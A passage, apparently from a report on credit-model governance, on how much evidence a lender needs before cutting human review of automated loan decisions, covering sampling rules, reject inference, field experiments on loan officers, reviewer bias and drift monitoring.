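| 5% of all applications | 500 | 92% | 1.2 |
| 1% of all applications | 100 | 39% | 6 |
| 5% within a group making up one-twentieth of applicants | 25 | 12% | 24 |

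A single sampling rate for all applicants protects small groups poorly. In the last row, the fault harms two or three of the group's 500 applicants each month, and the lender could easily go a year or more without reading one of the affected applicants' files. If it sampled 20% of the group instead of 5%, it would spend 25 more hours a month reading 75 more files, and would have a 95% chance of seeing an affected file within six months.

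A random sample is good evidence about the month it came from. Using it to predict next month's error rate also means assuming that nothing important has changed. The lender needs a rule for how many good months justify less checking, and manufacturers have had such rules for decades.

### How factories decide when to inspect less

In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each lot, a batch of goods made under similar conditions, and uses the number of defective items in the sample to decide whether to accept the whole lot. Today's rules derive from a US military standard and still reflect ideas from the Second World War, according to *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024).

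The last military version was the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The military cancelled it in 1995, but a civilian standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, keeps most of its procedures. The current text of Z1.4 is the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), which was still the active US standard in April, according to Vandenbemden (2026). ISO published the third edition of the international equivalent, ISO 2859-1, in January as *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

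These standards rely on an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate the buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of lots. Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection makes lots harder to accept, and reduced inspection generally uses smaller samples. The table lists the military standard's rules for moving between levels.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
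| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept ten lots in a row, total defects in the samples stay within a set limit, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot or accept one only under a special procedure, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
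| Tightened to no acceptance at all | Rejected lots reach five, and sampling resumes only after the supplier has taken corrective action |

Under the ISO rules, inspectors can move from normal to reduced inspection only after a running tally of good results reaches 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The 2026 edition adds a further stage, skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors leave some randomly chosen lots unchecked once the producer and product have qualified.

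A supplier needs ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and can lose it after one bad lot. ISO describes tighter inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, and reduced inspection as an incentive that the responsible authority may choose to offer.

To see why the rules are so uneven, suppose the example lender treats each month's 500 sampled files as a lot, and a month passes if reviewers find no more than two serious errors. A model with an error rate of 0.1% passes 99% of months, and a model with a rate of 0.5% passes 54%, so one good month is weak evidence that the lender has the better model. But the better model has an 87% chance of passing ten months in a row, while the worse one has about a 0.2% chance.

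A single failure is much stronger evidence, because the better model fails about one month in 70 and the worse one fails nearly every second month. A lender that returns to closer review unnecessarily wastes some staff time, but one that cuts review too early may harm applicants for months, and its smaller samples make the mistake harder to notice.

Lenders can borrow other parts of the system too. The Department of Defense's plans can cover records and administrative procedures. The switching rules apply separately to each class of defect, so a lender could relax its checks on income figures while keeping its checks on the reasons given for refusals. Reduced inspection also requires steady production, so a lender whose applications had just risen from 10,000 to 40,000 a month would not qualify.

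The analogy is much weaker for loan defaults, because an inspector can measure a machine part immediately, while a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower repays. A factory can also hold back a rejected lot, check every item and replace the defective ones, which a lender can't do if it samples decisions after they take effect.

The standards' assumptions also fit lending poorly. The military standard assumes a stable environment, which the economy is not. The American Society for Quality assumes that defects occur independently, but a misread tax return field affects many self-employed applicants at once. Under both standards, suppliers have no right to deliver defective items just because the average is within the limit, and a wrongly refused applicant has an even stronger complaint, however low the lender's error rate. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of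 JCGM 106:2012* points out that manufacturers themselves have been giving up regular mass sampling of finished goods for decades.

### Why repayment records flatter a model

Repayment records are always out of date. If a model's forecasts start to fail in January, the lender won't have full 12-month results for that month's loans until the following January. By then it will have made 72,000 loans using the failing model.

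Missed payments give earlier evidence. Suppose a third of defaults are apparent after four months, so the lender expects to see 60 of the 180 defaults it forecast for one month's loans by then. If defaults are running 20% above forecast, it will see about 72. Chance alone can move the count by about 15 in either direction, so one month's loans are not enough to show that the forecast is too low. Three months' loans would show about 216 early defaults instead of the expected 180, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

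Early repayment data are more useful for spotting problems than for ruling them out, because later defaults can have different causes. Borrowers who miss their first payments may have lied on the form or misjudged their budgets, while those who default in the tenth month may have lost a job after taking out the loan. A few good months could justify a small, easily reversed cut in human review, but not a move to reviewing only a 5% sample.

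A lender can't tell from good economic years alone how well a model will perform in a recession, no matter how many loans it makes in those years. Suppose one model works in any economy, and another relies on patterns that hold only while jobs are plentiful. In good years, 3% of the borrowers approved by either model default. In a recession, 5% of the first model's borrowers default, and 9% of the second's. The lender can't tell which model it has from good-year loans because both models produce the same default rate.

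The last long US recession ended in June 2009. The 2020 recession lasted two months, and government payments and pauses on loan repayments kept many borrowers from defaulting. A US lender that introduced its model in 2012 could have 14 years of results without having seen unemployment rise slowly and stay high.

Defaults also cluster, because borrowers share employers, regions and interest rates. If the outcomes of any two loans from the same period have a correlation of ρ, then n loans carry about as much information about the long-run default rate as this number of independent loans:

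effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at only 0.001, the example lender's 36,000 completed loans provide as much evidence as about 970 independent ones. Tripling the number of loans from the same period to 108,000 raises that figure to about 990, and adding more could never bring it above 1,000. Loans from a second period with different economic conditions could nearly double the figure.

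The same loans are better evidence that the model ranks applicants in the right order than that it predicts default rates accurately, since a shock that affects all borrowers may raise defaults at every score without changing the order. A lender can reasonably trust a model's ranking some years before it trusts the predicted default rates.

### Learning about declined applicants

A model that wrongly refuses thousands of people can still have a low default rate, because a repayment record covers only the applicants the lender approved. In the 2012 data from LendingClub, a US online lender, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans with known outcomes, of which 8,644 defaulted. Judging from the loan outcomes alone, the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

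*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and, as an experiment, approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of the applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

The researchers also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on its own borrowers. When they tested the model on past borrowers, about 1.4% of the loans it would approve appeared likely to go bad. When they tested it on a representative group of applicants, the figure was 21%. About 70% of the simulated applicants were bad risks, far more than most lenders see. The gap was also smaller when the lender approved a larger share of applicants. The example lender approves 60%, so its record is probably less misleading.

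Lenders often try to fill the gap by estimating how declined applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a method for testing models in which the lender uses an existing score to give each declined applicant a probability of default, draws possible outcomes at random many times, and averages the model's results. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers estimated that better testing gained $29.27 per loan, compared with $2.97 from using inferred outcomes to train a better model, for loans averaging $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes.

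*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is much more sceptical. It re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Its author co-wrote an earlier analysis that corrected for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, but now concludes that the data are not enough to identify the error this was meant to correct. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with reject inference, which estimates those missing outcomes, can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of bad loans it catches, falls sharply.

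Kozodoi and colleagues could check their estimates against random approvals, while the German bank had no outcomes for anyone it declined. Without such a check, a lender that infers outcomes from its own model's scores is partly assuming that the model is accurate, so the results are a poor basis for cutting human review.

Reviewers can make the problem worse by overriding the model based on something that isn't in the data. The approved group then differs from the declined group in ways the lender cannot measure later. A lender in the full-review stage should have reviewers record the facts behind each override in a form that analysts can use.

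Credit reports provide some evidence about declined applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used them to see how rejected US mortgage applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage. But applicants refused by every lender have no other loans to observe.

A lender with many human reviewers can also compare strict ones with lenient ones. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2018), at a high-cost UK lender that assigned applications to reviewers almost at random. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 5,500 of 10,000 applicants and 160 default, while a lenient one approves 6,000 of a similar 10,000 and 200 default. The extra 500 loans produced 40 extra defaults, a rate of 8%. Because of chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1%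 to 15%, so the lender would need far more decisions than this. It should collect them before it cuts human review, because the method depends on having reviewers who differ in strictness.

These methods reveal most about people near the cutoff. *How Costly is Noise?* estimates that borrowers who only just qualified defaulted one to six percentage points more often than their group's average. People far below the cutoff may be much riskier, or the model may be wrong about them, and the lender can find out only by lending to some of them.

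In a large trial described in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a Nigerian digital lender approved 4% of new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020 regardless of their credit score. The first loans were for at most $36. Larger loans make this kind of trial expensive, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns, because the lender has to lend to high-risk people it would normally refuse.

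If the example lender approved a random 2% of the 4,000 applications it refuses each month, it would make 80 extra loans a month. If 15% of them defaulted at $3,000 each, it would lose $36,000 a month before counting any interest earned. After lending this way for a year and waiting another, it would have 960 outcomes and would know the default rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. Limiting the trial to applicants with scores from 580 to 600, where the model predicts default rates between 4.8% and 9.1%, would cut the losses to about $17,000 a month. Smaller loans would cut them further, but people who repay $200 may still be unable to repay $5,000.

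Experimental loans can also harm borrowers, since those who default end up with debt and a damaged credit record. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only when the lender's assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a lender there would have to keep experimental loans close to its cutoff. Such a trial could still show whether the cutoff is too high and excludes creditworthy applicants.

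### When a record should restart

ISO applies its inspection rules separately to each production process, even within one company. By analogy, a new version of a model should start with no track record. But a lender can reuse more of its evidence than a factory can, because whether a past borrower repaid doesn't depend on which version approved the loan. The lender can test the new version on old loans, provided it didn't use them to build that version and the loan terms are similar.

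Suppose the example lender retrains its model. Out of 10,000 applicants, the new version refuses 200 whom the old one would have approved, and approves 200 whom the old one would have refused. Old loans are evidence about the 5,800 applicants both versions would approve and about the newly refused 200, but they provide almost no evidence about the newly approved 200. The lender could have a person review those 200 files each month, which would take about 67 hours, instead of going back to reviewing all 10,000.

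| Change | Evidence the lender can keep | Evidence it has to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Old loans that it did not use to build the new version | Repayment by applicants whom only the new version approves |
| New data source | Repayment results, if the new data match the old for the same people | Error rates in files that use the new source |
| Lower cutoff | Results above the old cutoff | Repayment by applicants between the two cutoffs |
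| Higher cutoff | Results for everyone it still approves | Nothing on approvals, but it will no longer see how the newly refused would have repaid |
| Vendor's update to a generative system | Results it can reproduce on saved files | Everything else |

The tax software that misread self-employed applicants' income belongs in the second row. The credit model had not changed, and its repayment record was still accurate for the old data. A lender that restarts its record only when the model changes would not have known to recheck those files.

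A vendor's update to a generative system is the hardest case, because the lender may not know what changed, or even that anything did. The lender can ask for a fixed version and advance notice in the contract. After an update, it can test the system on saved files whose correct answers staff have already established. Even if all 300 results in a test are correct, the error rate on files of that kind could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. The lender should run each file more than once, since the answers can vary. It also needs to check new files by hand, since the saved ones won't include document types that appeared later.

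Frequent retraining makes a strict restart impractical. A lender that retrains every three months replaces each version before that version's loans have completed a 12-month outcome window. It could instead judge the retraining procedure by how earlier versions turned out. But even if all eight versions over two years performed well, up to 31% of the versions the procedure produces could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence. (This figure uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/8), because 3/n is too rough for so few cases.) A lender that wants to rely on its track record therefore has a reason to retrain less often, though this leaves it more exposed to drift, a change in applicants or in how their data relate to repayment.

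### What would justify a 5% sample

The example lender should set a maximum rate of serious file errors before it looks at any results. Suppose it chooses 0.1%, or ten files a month, and planted test files show that reviewers catch 70% of errors. A month of full review then counts as 7,000 files instead of 10,000, and the lender meets its standard if reviewers find no more than two serious errors. For a group that makes up one-twentieth of applicants, it would need about 4,300 files in which reviewers find no serious errors, which would take almost nine months.

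Evidence about repayment takes longer. After 18 months, the lender has 36,000 loans with completed outcome windows. Defaults should be close to the forecast overall and within each range of scores. The lender also needs to know how the model would perform without human reviewers, who decline 400 applicants a month whom the model would approve. If the lender approves a random 80 of those 400 each month for the first six months, it will have 480 outcomes. If 10% default, it will know the default rate to within about 2.7 percentage points and can work out what removing the reviewers would cost. During the same six months, the lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants who score just below the cutoff, which would give it some evidence about the model's refusals.

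If all these results are good, the lender can switch to reviewing the full refer band and a random 5% of the remaining files. Under the factory rule, it would then wait for ten good monthly samples before removing any of the refer band from full review, which it could do 28 months after launch at the earliest. Reviewing 1,500 referred files a month for those ten extra months would take about 5,000 hours, compared with 33,000 for reviewing everything.

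Even then, the evidence would justify a 5% sample only for small loans, where a mistake does less harm. The lender should review a larger share of applications from groups with few applicants. Reviewers should still check every application that scores close to the cutoff, unless the random trials show that they add little there.

Waiting 28 months would probably not give the lender any evidence from a recession. The lender could test the model on loans from 2008 and 2009 if it has the data, though lending and borrowers have changed since. Otherwise it would be cutting review on evidence from good years alone. It should do so only if it has already decided what rise in unemployment or missed payments would lead it to restore review, and has kept enough trained staff to do it.

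## Whether human reviewers improve credit decisions

Keeping trained reviewers is worthwhile only if they decide some cases better than the model would alone. Some field experiments on this compare a model with people who work without it, and others compare people who see the model's score with people who don't. These comparisons can give different results because a model can outperform an underwriter overall and still make mistakes that the underwriter would catch.

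### Underwriters against an automated system

In 2013, a large US car-finance company launched an automated underwriting system and randomly assigned each loan application to either the system or a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about 2 million applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and had a default rate 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. Their interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher, so borrowers paid for some of the extra profit.

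According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters and the automated system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse than the system on riskier and more complex ones. Lenders often send their hardest cases to a person, and this result suggests they should first ask what the person will add. However, the underwriters were not checking the system's decisions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have improved them.

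### What a reviewer can learn that the model can't

Reviewers have the best chance of improving on a model when they know something that isn't in its data. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that sold to business customers on credit. Credit2B, a credit information company, used a neural network to give the suppliers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommendation.

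Over the next two months, the share of credit that went overdue fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms with accounts, the slider made no detectable difference, perhaps because the model already had most of the information the suppliers had.

These results are short-term, and a payment a few days late is much less serious than a default. The other suppliers could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello sat on the advisory board of Credit2B, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

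A Chinese lender to small firms provides evidence over a longer period, because it removed its human reviewers and later brought them back. People made its decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. A 24% cap on interest rates then limited how much the lender could charge risky borrowers, and competition pushed it towards firms that were harder to judge from data. Now a loan officer sees the model's recommendation, meets each applicant online for about 30 minutes, and makes the final decision.

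Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. They estimated what each loan would have earned on the model's terms. On average, the officers added profit worth 0.209% of the amount lent, but they reduced profit on about 43% of loans. After the researchers trimmed the extremes, the worst intervention cost 23.6% of the amount lent and the best gained 11.4%.

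Even the small average gain is uncertain. The officers approved 27% more credit than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and over longer periods. Average profit per yuan of credit approved was about 8.1% under the officers' decisions and 9.5% under the model's, so the gain came mainly from lending more. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on either set of terms. The company also recovers nearly all the principal it lends, partly by contacting the relatives and business associates of people who don't pay. A lender that loses money on defaults might not gain from larger loans in the same way.

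The officers' notes are better evidence of what a person can contribute. Officers added more profit when they had recorded facts such as the firm's prospects, support from the owner's family or the explanation for a lawsuit. The differences were roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of the amount lent.

Human reviewers may sometimes improve credit decisions even without new information. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compares borrowers whom LendingClub randomly selected for human verification with unverified borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases predicted defaults that the model's rate had not. Woo, Kim and Ryu conclude that reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the model, though they think some of the increases were just caution. If verification also brought in documents such as payslips, new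 information could explain part of the result.

### Choosing when to disagree

A reviewer who knows more than the model still has to recognise the cases where that knowledge matters. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on loan evaluation in which people worked with an algorithm that was already highly accurate. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that decisions improved because people corrected mistakes in a small number of cases. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

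Some of the evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They did not override it much more often than the others, but they chose their overrides better, because they could spot cases where the factors seemed to contradict each other. Lu told ASU News that people and the algorithm together refused fewer good borrowers, without approving significantly more bad ones.

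Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar benefit at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation from the model. Explanations may have helped here, unlike in most of the research Green cites, because the evaluators had enough information to check them.

In all of these experiments, the machine supplied a score, a recommendation or loan terms. A reviewer who works from a credit memo drafted by a language model has a harder task, because the memo may leave out the fact that would have prompted an override. The results are therefore a poor guide to that kind of review unless the reviewer also reads the original documents.

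### Pay, fatigue and the timing of the score

Reviewers with useful information may still have reasons to misuse it. The car-finance company required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders, so they had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could offer a lower rate. Among loans just below the limit, those underwritten by the automated system were 8 percentage points less likely to have defaulted after 36 months than those underwritten by people.

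Chen and colleagues found similar conflicts at the Chinese lender. Officers added less profit when they came from the borrower's hometown, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or when the colleague who brought in the application worked in a remote area, where supervision was difficult. Each of these conflicts reduced the profit officers added by about 0.6 to 1% of the amount lent, more than any of the recorded facts added.

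In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. The conflicts then did less harm, and the officers' extra information became more valuable. But officers who distrusted the model, or who were working at peak hours or around national holidays, reduced profit by more than before, apparently because of the policy.

A lender may have good reason to accept some loan losses. Costello and colleagues found that suppliers with the slider had worse payment results from customers that several suppliers were competing for, but their total orders grew by 68% more than those of other suppliers. A supplier can accept late payment in return for a sale. A bank that only makes the loan has less to gain, so it should be more suspicious when reviewers relax its terms to win business.

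Reviewers may also work differently if they know that a score is coming. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran an experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small firms. Credit committees in eight branches decided 1,421 applications for loans averaging about $1,550. The researchers randomly chose whether a committee would see no score, see the score at the start, or record a provisional decision and then see the score.

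Committees sometimes failed to reach a decision and passed the case to a regional manager or sent the loan officer back for more information. Scores reduced the number of these undecided cases by about 42%. In the group that made a provisional decision before seeing the score, three-quarters of the improvement came at that first stage, and committees almost never changed their decisions afterwards. The score also used only information that the loan officers had already collected. The score therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving committees a reason to use what they knew.

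Committees with scores spent about 45 seconds (16%) longer on each file. The randomised comparison found no clear effect on defaults. A comparison between branches suggested that scores reduced the default rate by 1.2 percentage points, but this evidence is weaker.

Showing committees the score later did not noticeably change the quality of their loans. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, people who judged first were less accurate once the AI had failed. Lenders therefore have little reason to expect that hiding the score at first will, by itself, improve decisions. A provisional decision is still useful as a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

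### Consumer and small-business loans

These findings support human review more strongly for small-business loans than for consumer loans. A credit bureau usually has years of payment history for a consumer, while a small firm may have no audited accounts and may depend on one large contract, which a loan officer can ask to see. Small-business loans also tend to be larger, so a better decision is worth more.

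At $40 an hour, a 30-minute interview costs $20. If it adds 0.209% of the amount lent, as at the Chinese lender, it pays for itself only on loans of about $9,600 or more. The actual threshold would be higher because the lender also interviews applicants it then refuses. It would be lower if the lender could identify the cases where its officers do harm and leave those to the model.

The type of loan is only a rough guide to whether reviewers help. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Liu of another Chinese small-business lender, where a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers. The officers used less data and gave too much weight to the most striking information. LendingClub's reviewers, by contrast, seem to have improved decisions somewhat on ordinary personal loans. The table applies these results to the example lender.

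| Case | What a person can add | Likely value of review |
|---|---|---|
| Large loan to a small firm with few public records | Facts from the owner, customers or contracts | High, if the reviewer's pay doesn't reward approvals alone |
| Consumer who disputes an entry on a credit report | Documents that correct the data | High for the applicant, whatever the size of the loan |
| Score near the cutoff, with a complete file | A second reading of the same data | Uncertain, so the lender should test it |
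| Complex file, with no way to get more information | A judgment on many facts at once | Low, and possibly negative |
| Small loan to an applicant far above the cutoff | Very little | Less than the cost |

### Discrimination by reviewers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes* reports an experiment in which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received fair advice from an AI system and others biased advice. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased advice as the fair advice, which suggests that human review is not an effective safeguard against a biased model, though lenders sometimes present it as one.

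Fair AI advice made the professionals' decisions less biased, but their own prejudices still had an effect. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that fairness requires more than human checks on AI suggestions. The study was an experiment, so it can't show how often lenders' staff discriminate in practice.

Dobbie and colleagues used real loans to test for bias by comparing strict and lenient reviewers at a UK lender. If reviewers hold two groups to the same standard, the applicants they only just approve should be equally profitable in both. If those from one group are more profitable, the reviewers have demanded more of that group. The test showed bias against immigrants and older applicants when it used long-run profit, but not when it used short-run defaults, which the lender used to evaluate its reviewers. A lender could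 therefore miss discrimination if it checked only its own performance figures.

Research on race and other group differences also gives lenders reason to check how their staff use discretion. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier work by Bartlett, D'Acunto and others in which automated lenders discriminated less than traditional ones. Adding a reviewer can therefore introduce a disparity as well as remove one, although a model can also be unfair, as Upstart's approval gap showed.

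The example lender can look for this by comparing overrides among applicants with similar scores. Suppose that, among applicants who miss the cutoff by fewer than ten points, reviewers approve 12% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants. The files may contain facts that explain the gap. To check, the lender can remove names, addresses and other signs of race from a sample of these files and have a second group of reviewers decide them. If the gap disappears, the removed details probably influenced the first group's decisions.

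### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Many proposals for human review would have the model decide when it is confident and a person decide when it isn't. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a predicted default probability p is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the default probability is 50%. It suits a model that predicts whichever outcome is more likely, but most lenders set their cutoff far below 50%. At the example lender's cutoff of 4.8%, entropy is about 0.28. For an applicant with a 9.1% default probability, it is about 0.44. A lender that sent its highest-entropy cases to reviewers would therefore pick clear refusals ahead of borderline cases.

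Distance from the cutoff is a better way to find borderline cases, but it doesn't measure how reliable the model's estimate is. Some uncertainty about whether an applicant will default comes from chance events, such as a future illness, and no reviewer can remove it. Some comes from a shortage of similar borrowers in the model's data. The lender can estimate the uncertainty caused by this shortage by building 20 versions of the model from different samples of past loans. If their default probabilities range from 4% to 6% for one applicant and from 2% to 12% for another, a reviewer who can ask for more information is likely to be more useful for the second applicant.

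The second applicant is also more likely to come from a group to which lenders have made few loans. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens to such applicants under UK law when an uncertain prediction is hidden from the reviewer and when it is shown with a warning flag. Both methods use the same threshold for everyone but can still disadvantage some groups.

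If the lender hides the prediction from the reviewer, applicants from underrepresented groups are more likely to wait for a manual decision and to depend on which loan officer they get. That officer may also be no better than the model at predicting whether the applicant will repay. Sargeant and colleagues argue that showing the prediction with a warning flag is easier to defend under the Equality Act 2010, because the reviewer keeps the information in the prediction. They are unsure whether the flag leads to better decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty.

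Suppose 1,000 of the example lender's 10,000 applicants have short credit histories. The lender sends 30% of them to reviewers, compared with about 13% of everyone else. If reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants and the model wrongly refuses 5%, the overall rate of wrongful refusal is 6.5% for people with short histories and about 5.7% for others. The routing produces this gap even though the reviewers treat both groups alike. If reviewers wrongly refused only 2%, people with short histories would be wrongly refused less often than others, at 4.1% compared with 4.6%.

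The fairness of routing depends heavily on whether reviewers do better than the model on the cases they receive. The lender should give reviewers time to contact applicants, but set a deadline so that flagged applicants don't wait much longer than others. It also needs to check calibration within each group, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions about a group and never flag its members.

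### Measuring what reviewers add

A lender can measure its reviewers' effect on profit without repayment data for declined applicants. It has to choose at random which applications get human review, then compare the average profit per application with and without review. Refused applications count as zero because they make no profit or loss.

Suppose the example lender has 18,000 referred applications in a year. It gives half to reviewers and lets the model decide the other half alone. A repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $3,000.

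| | Model alone | Reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Approved | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Defaults | 200 | 160 |
| Total profit before review costs | $360,000 | $488,000 |
| Profit per application | $40.00 | $54.22 |

The reviewers add $14.22 per application, barely more than the $13.33 that a 20-minute review costs. Chance could account for much of that gain, because even after a year of lending and another year of waiting for outcomes, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about $1 to $27 per application. A lender with fewer referred cases would need to run the test for longer.

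Profit doesn't measure the harm to people wrongly refused, who may lose much more than the $200 the lender would have earned. To count wrong refusals, the lender needs a small trial of random approvals like the one in the previous section. It should also keep appeals open to everyone in the test, including applicants the model refuses without human review.

Individual reviewers are harder to judge. If five people share the 18,000 files at random, each decides 3,600 a year and approves about 2,000. At a 4% default rate, each would have about 80 defaults, but chance alone could produce from about 62 to 98. A manager who rewarded the reviewer with the fewest defaults would often be rewarding luck. The lender can learn faster by having two reviewers separately decide the same 200 files and then explain their disagreements.

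### Signs of token review

The lender also needs to know sooner than this whether reviewers are really examining the files. Agreement with the model is the easiest figure to collect, but it can mislead. BancaMia's committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, but loan officers had already screened the applicants, and the committees changed the amount on most of the loans they approved. A lender that counted only approvals and refusals would miss those changes and might mistake the committees' review for rubber-stamping.

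Lenders can learn more from agreement rates by comparing them across different kinds of file. If reviewers agree with the model 96% of the time overall, they should agree less often when an applicant's documents contradict the data. If the rate is still 96% in those cases, they probably aren't reading the documents.

When BancaMia's committees had scores, they spent the extra time mostly on the files that took longest anyway. A reviewer who spends five minutes on every file may be paying less attention than one who spends two minutes on most and 20 on a few.

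| Figure | When it suggests token review | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | It is just as high when the evidence conflicts | The conflicts are too small to matter |
| Changes to loan terms | Reviewers can change the terms but almost never do | The model's terms are already suitable |
| Time per file | Difficult files take no longer than easy ones | The lender has misjudged which files are difficult |
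| Provisional decisions | Reviewers nearly always switch to the model's answer | The model is usually right when they disagree |
| Reversals on appeal | Appeals succeed as often after a human refusal as after an automatic one | Applicants sent new evidence with their appeals |

For the last figure, the lender should separate appeals that succeed because of new evidence from those that succeed on facts already in the file. Suppose 20 of 100 appeals against reviewers' refusals succeed on facts already in the file, compared with 22 of 100 against automatic refusals. The first review then seems to have caught almost no mistakes. With so few appeals, though, chance could hide a real difference of about 11 percentage points, so the lender should combine several months of results.

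None of these figures works well as a target. Reviewers who must override 5% of decisions will do so even when fewer need overriding, and Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that unnecessary disagreement makes decisions worse. Reviewers who must spend ten minutes on a file can leave it open without reading it. A manager who sees a suspicious figure should read a few of the files with the reviewer and ask what they checked.

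## Which signals show that a model needs closer review

Agreement rates and reading times help a manager judge the reviewers. A lender that has cut its reviews also needs figures that would reveal a fault in the model. Some of these are available within hours but contain no information about repayment. The default rate measures repayment directly, but the lender has to wait a year or more for it.

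| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Missing, misread or changed inputs | Wrong values that look normal | Hours or days |
| Drift in inputs and scores | A change in who applies | A change in how the same kinds of people repay | A week to a month |
| Approval rates | A sudden change in decisions | Changes that cancel each other out | A week to a month |
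| Overrides | Facts the model lacks or misreads | Errors in files nobody reads | About a month |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that applicants notice | Errors in applicants' favour, and people who give up | One to three months |
| Early missed payments | Fraud, unaffordable loans and some forecasts that are too low | Defaults with later causes, such as job loss | Two to six months |
| Defaults | Forecasts that are too low or too high | Mistakes about refused applicants | 12 to 24 months |

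OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) similarly separated front-end reports, which track changes in applicants, from back-end reports, which track how their loans perform. It described the front-end reports as an early warning. The OCC expected banks with many loans to report at least quarterly, but accepted that a small bank might need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to make enough loans for a valid analysis.

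### Data faults

A lender can check its data on the day it arrives. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to verify that a model's inputs remained accurate and complete, and warned that user-built tools such as spreadsheets were particularly prone to error.

A check for missing fields would not catch the misread tax returns described earlier, because the software recorded an income for everyone. The lender would have to check whether the incomes had changed. Suppose 50 self-employed people apply each working day, and ten of them normally have a recorded income below $20,000. After the fault, 25 do. The standard error, the typical size of a chance variation in such a count, is:

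standard error = √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8

The excess of 15 is more than five standard errors, so the lender could find the fault in one day. If the lender checked all 500 daily applicants together, of whom 100 normally had an income that low, the same 15 extra cases would be only 1.7 standard errors.

Inputs can also change for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit report for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every file. The applicants are as creditworthy as before, but the model gives some of them worse scores.

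### Drift and the population stability index

Lenders usually measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share when the lender built the model:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

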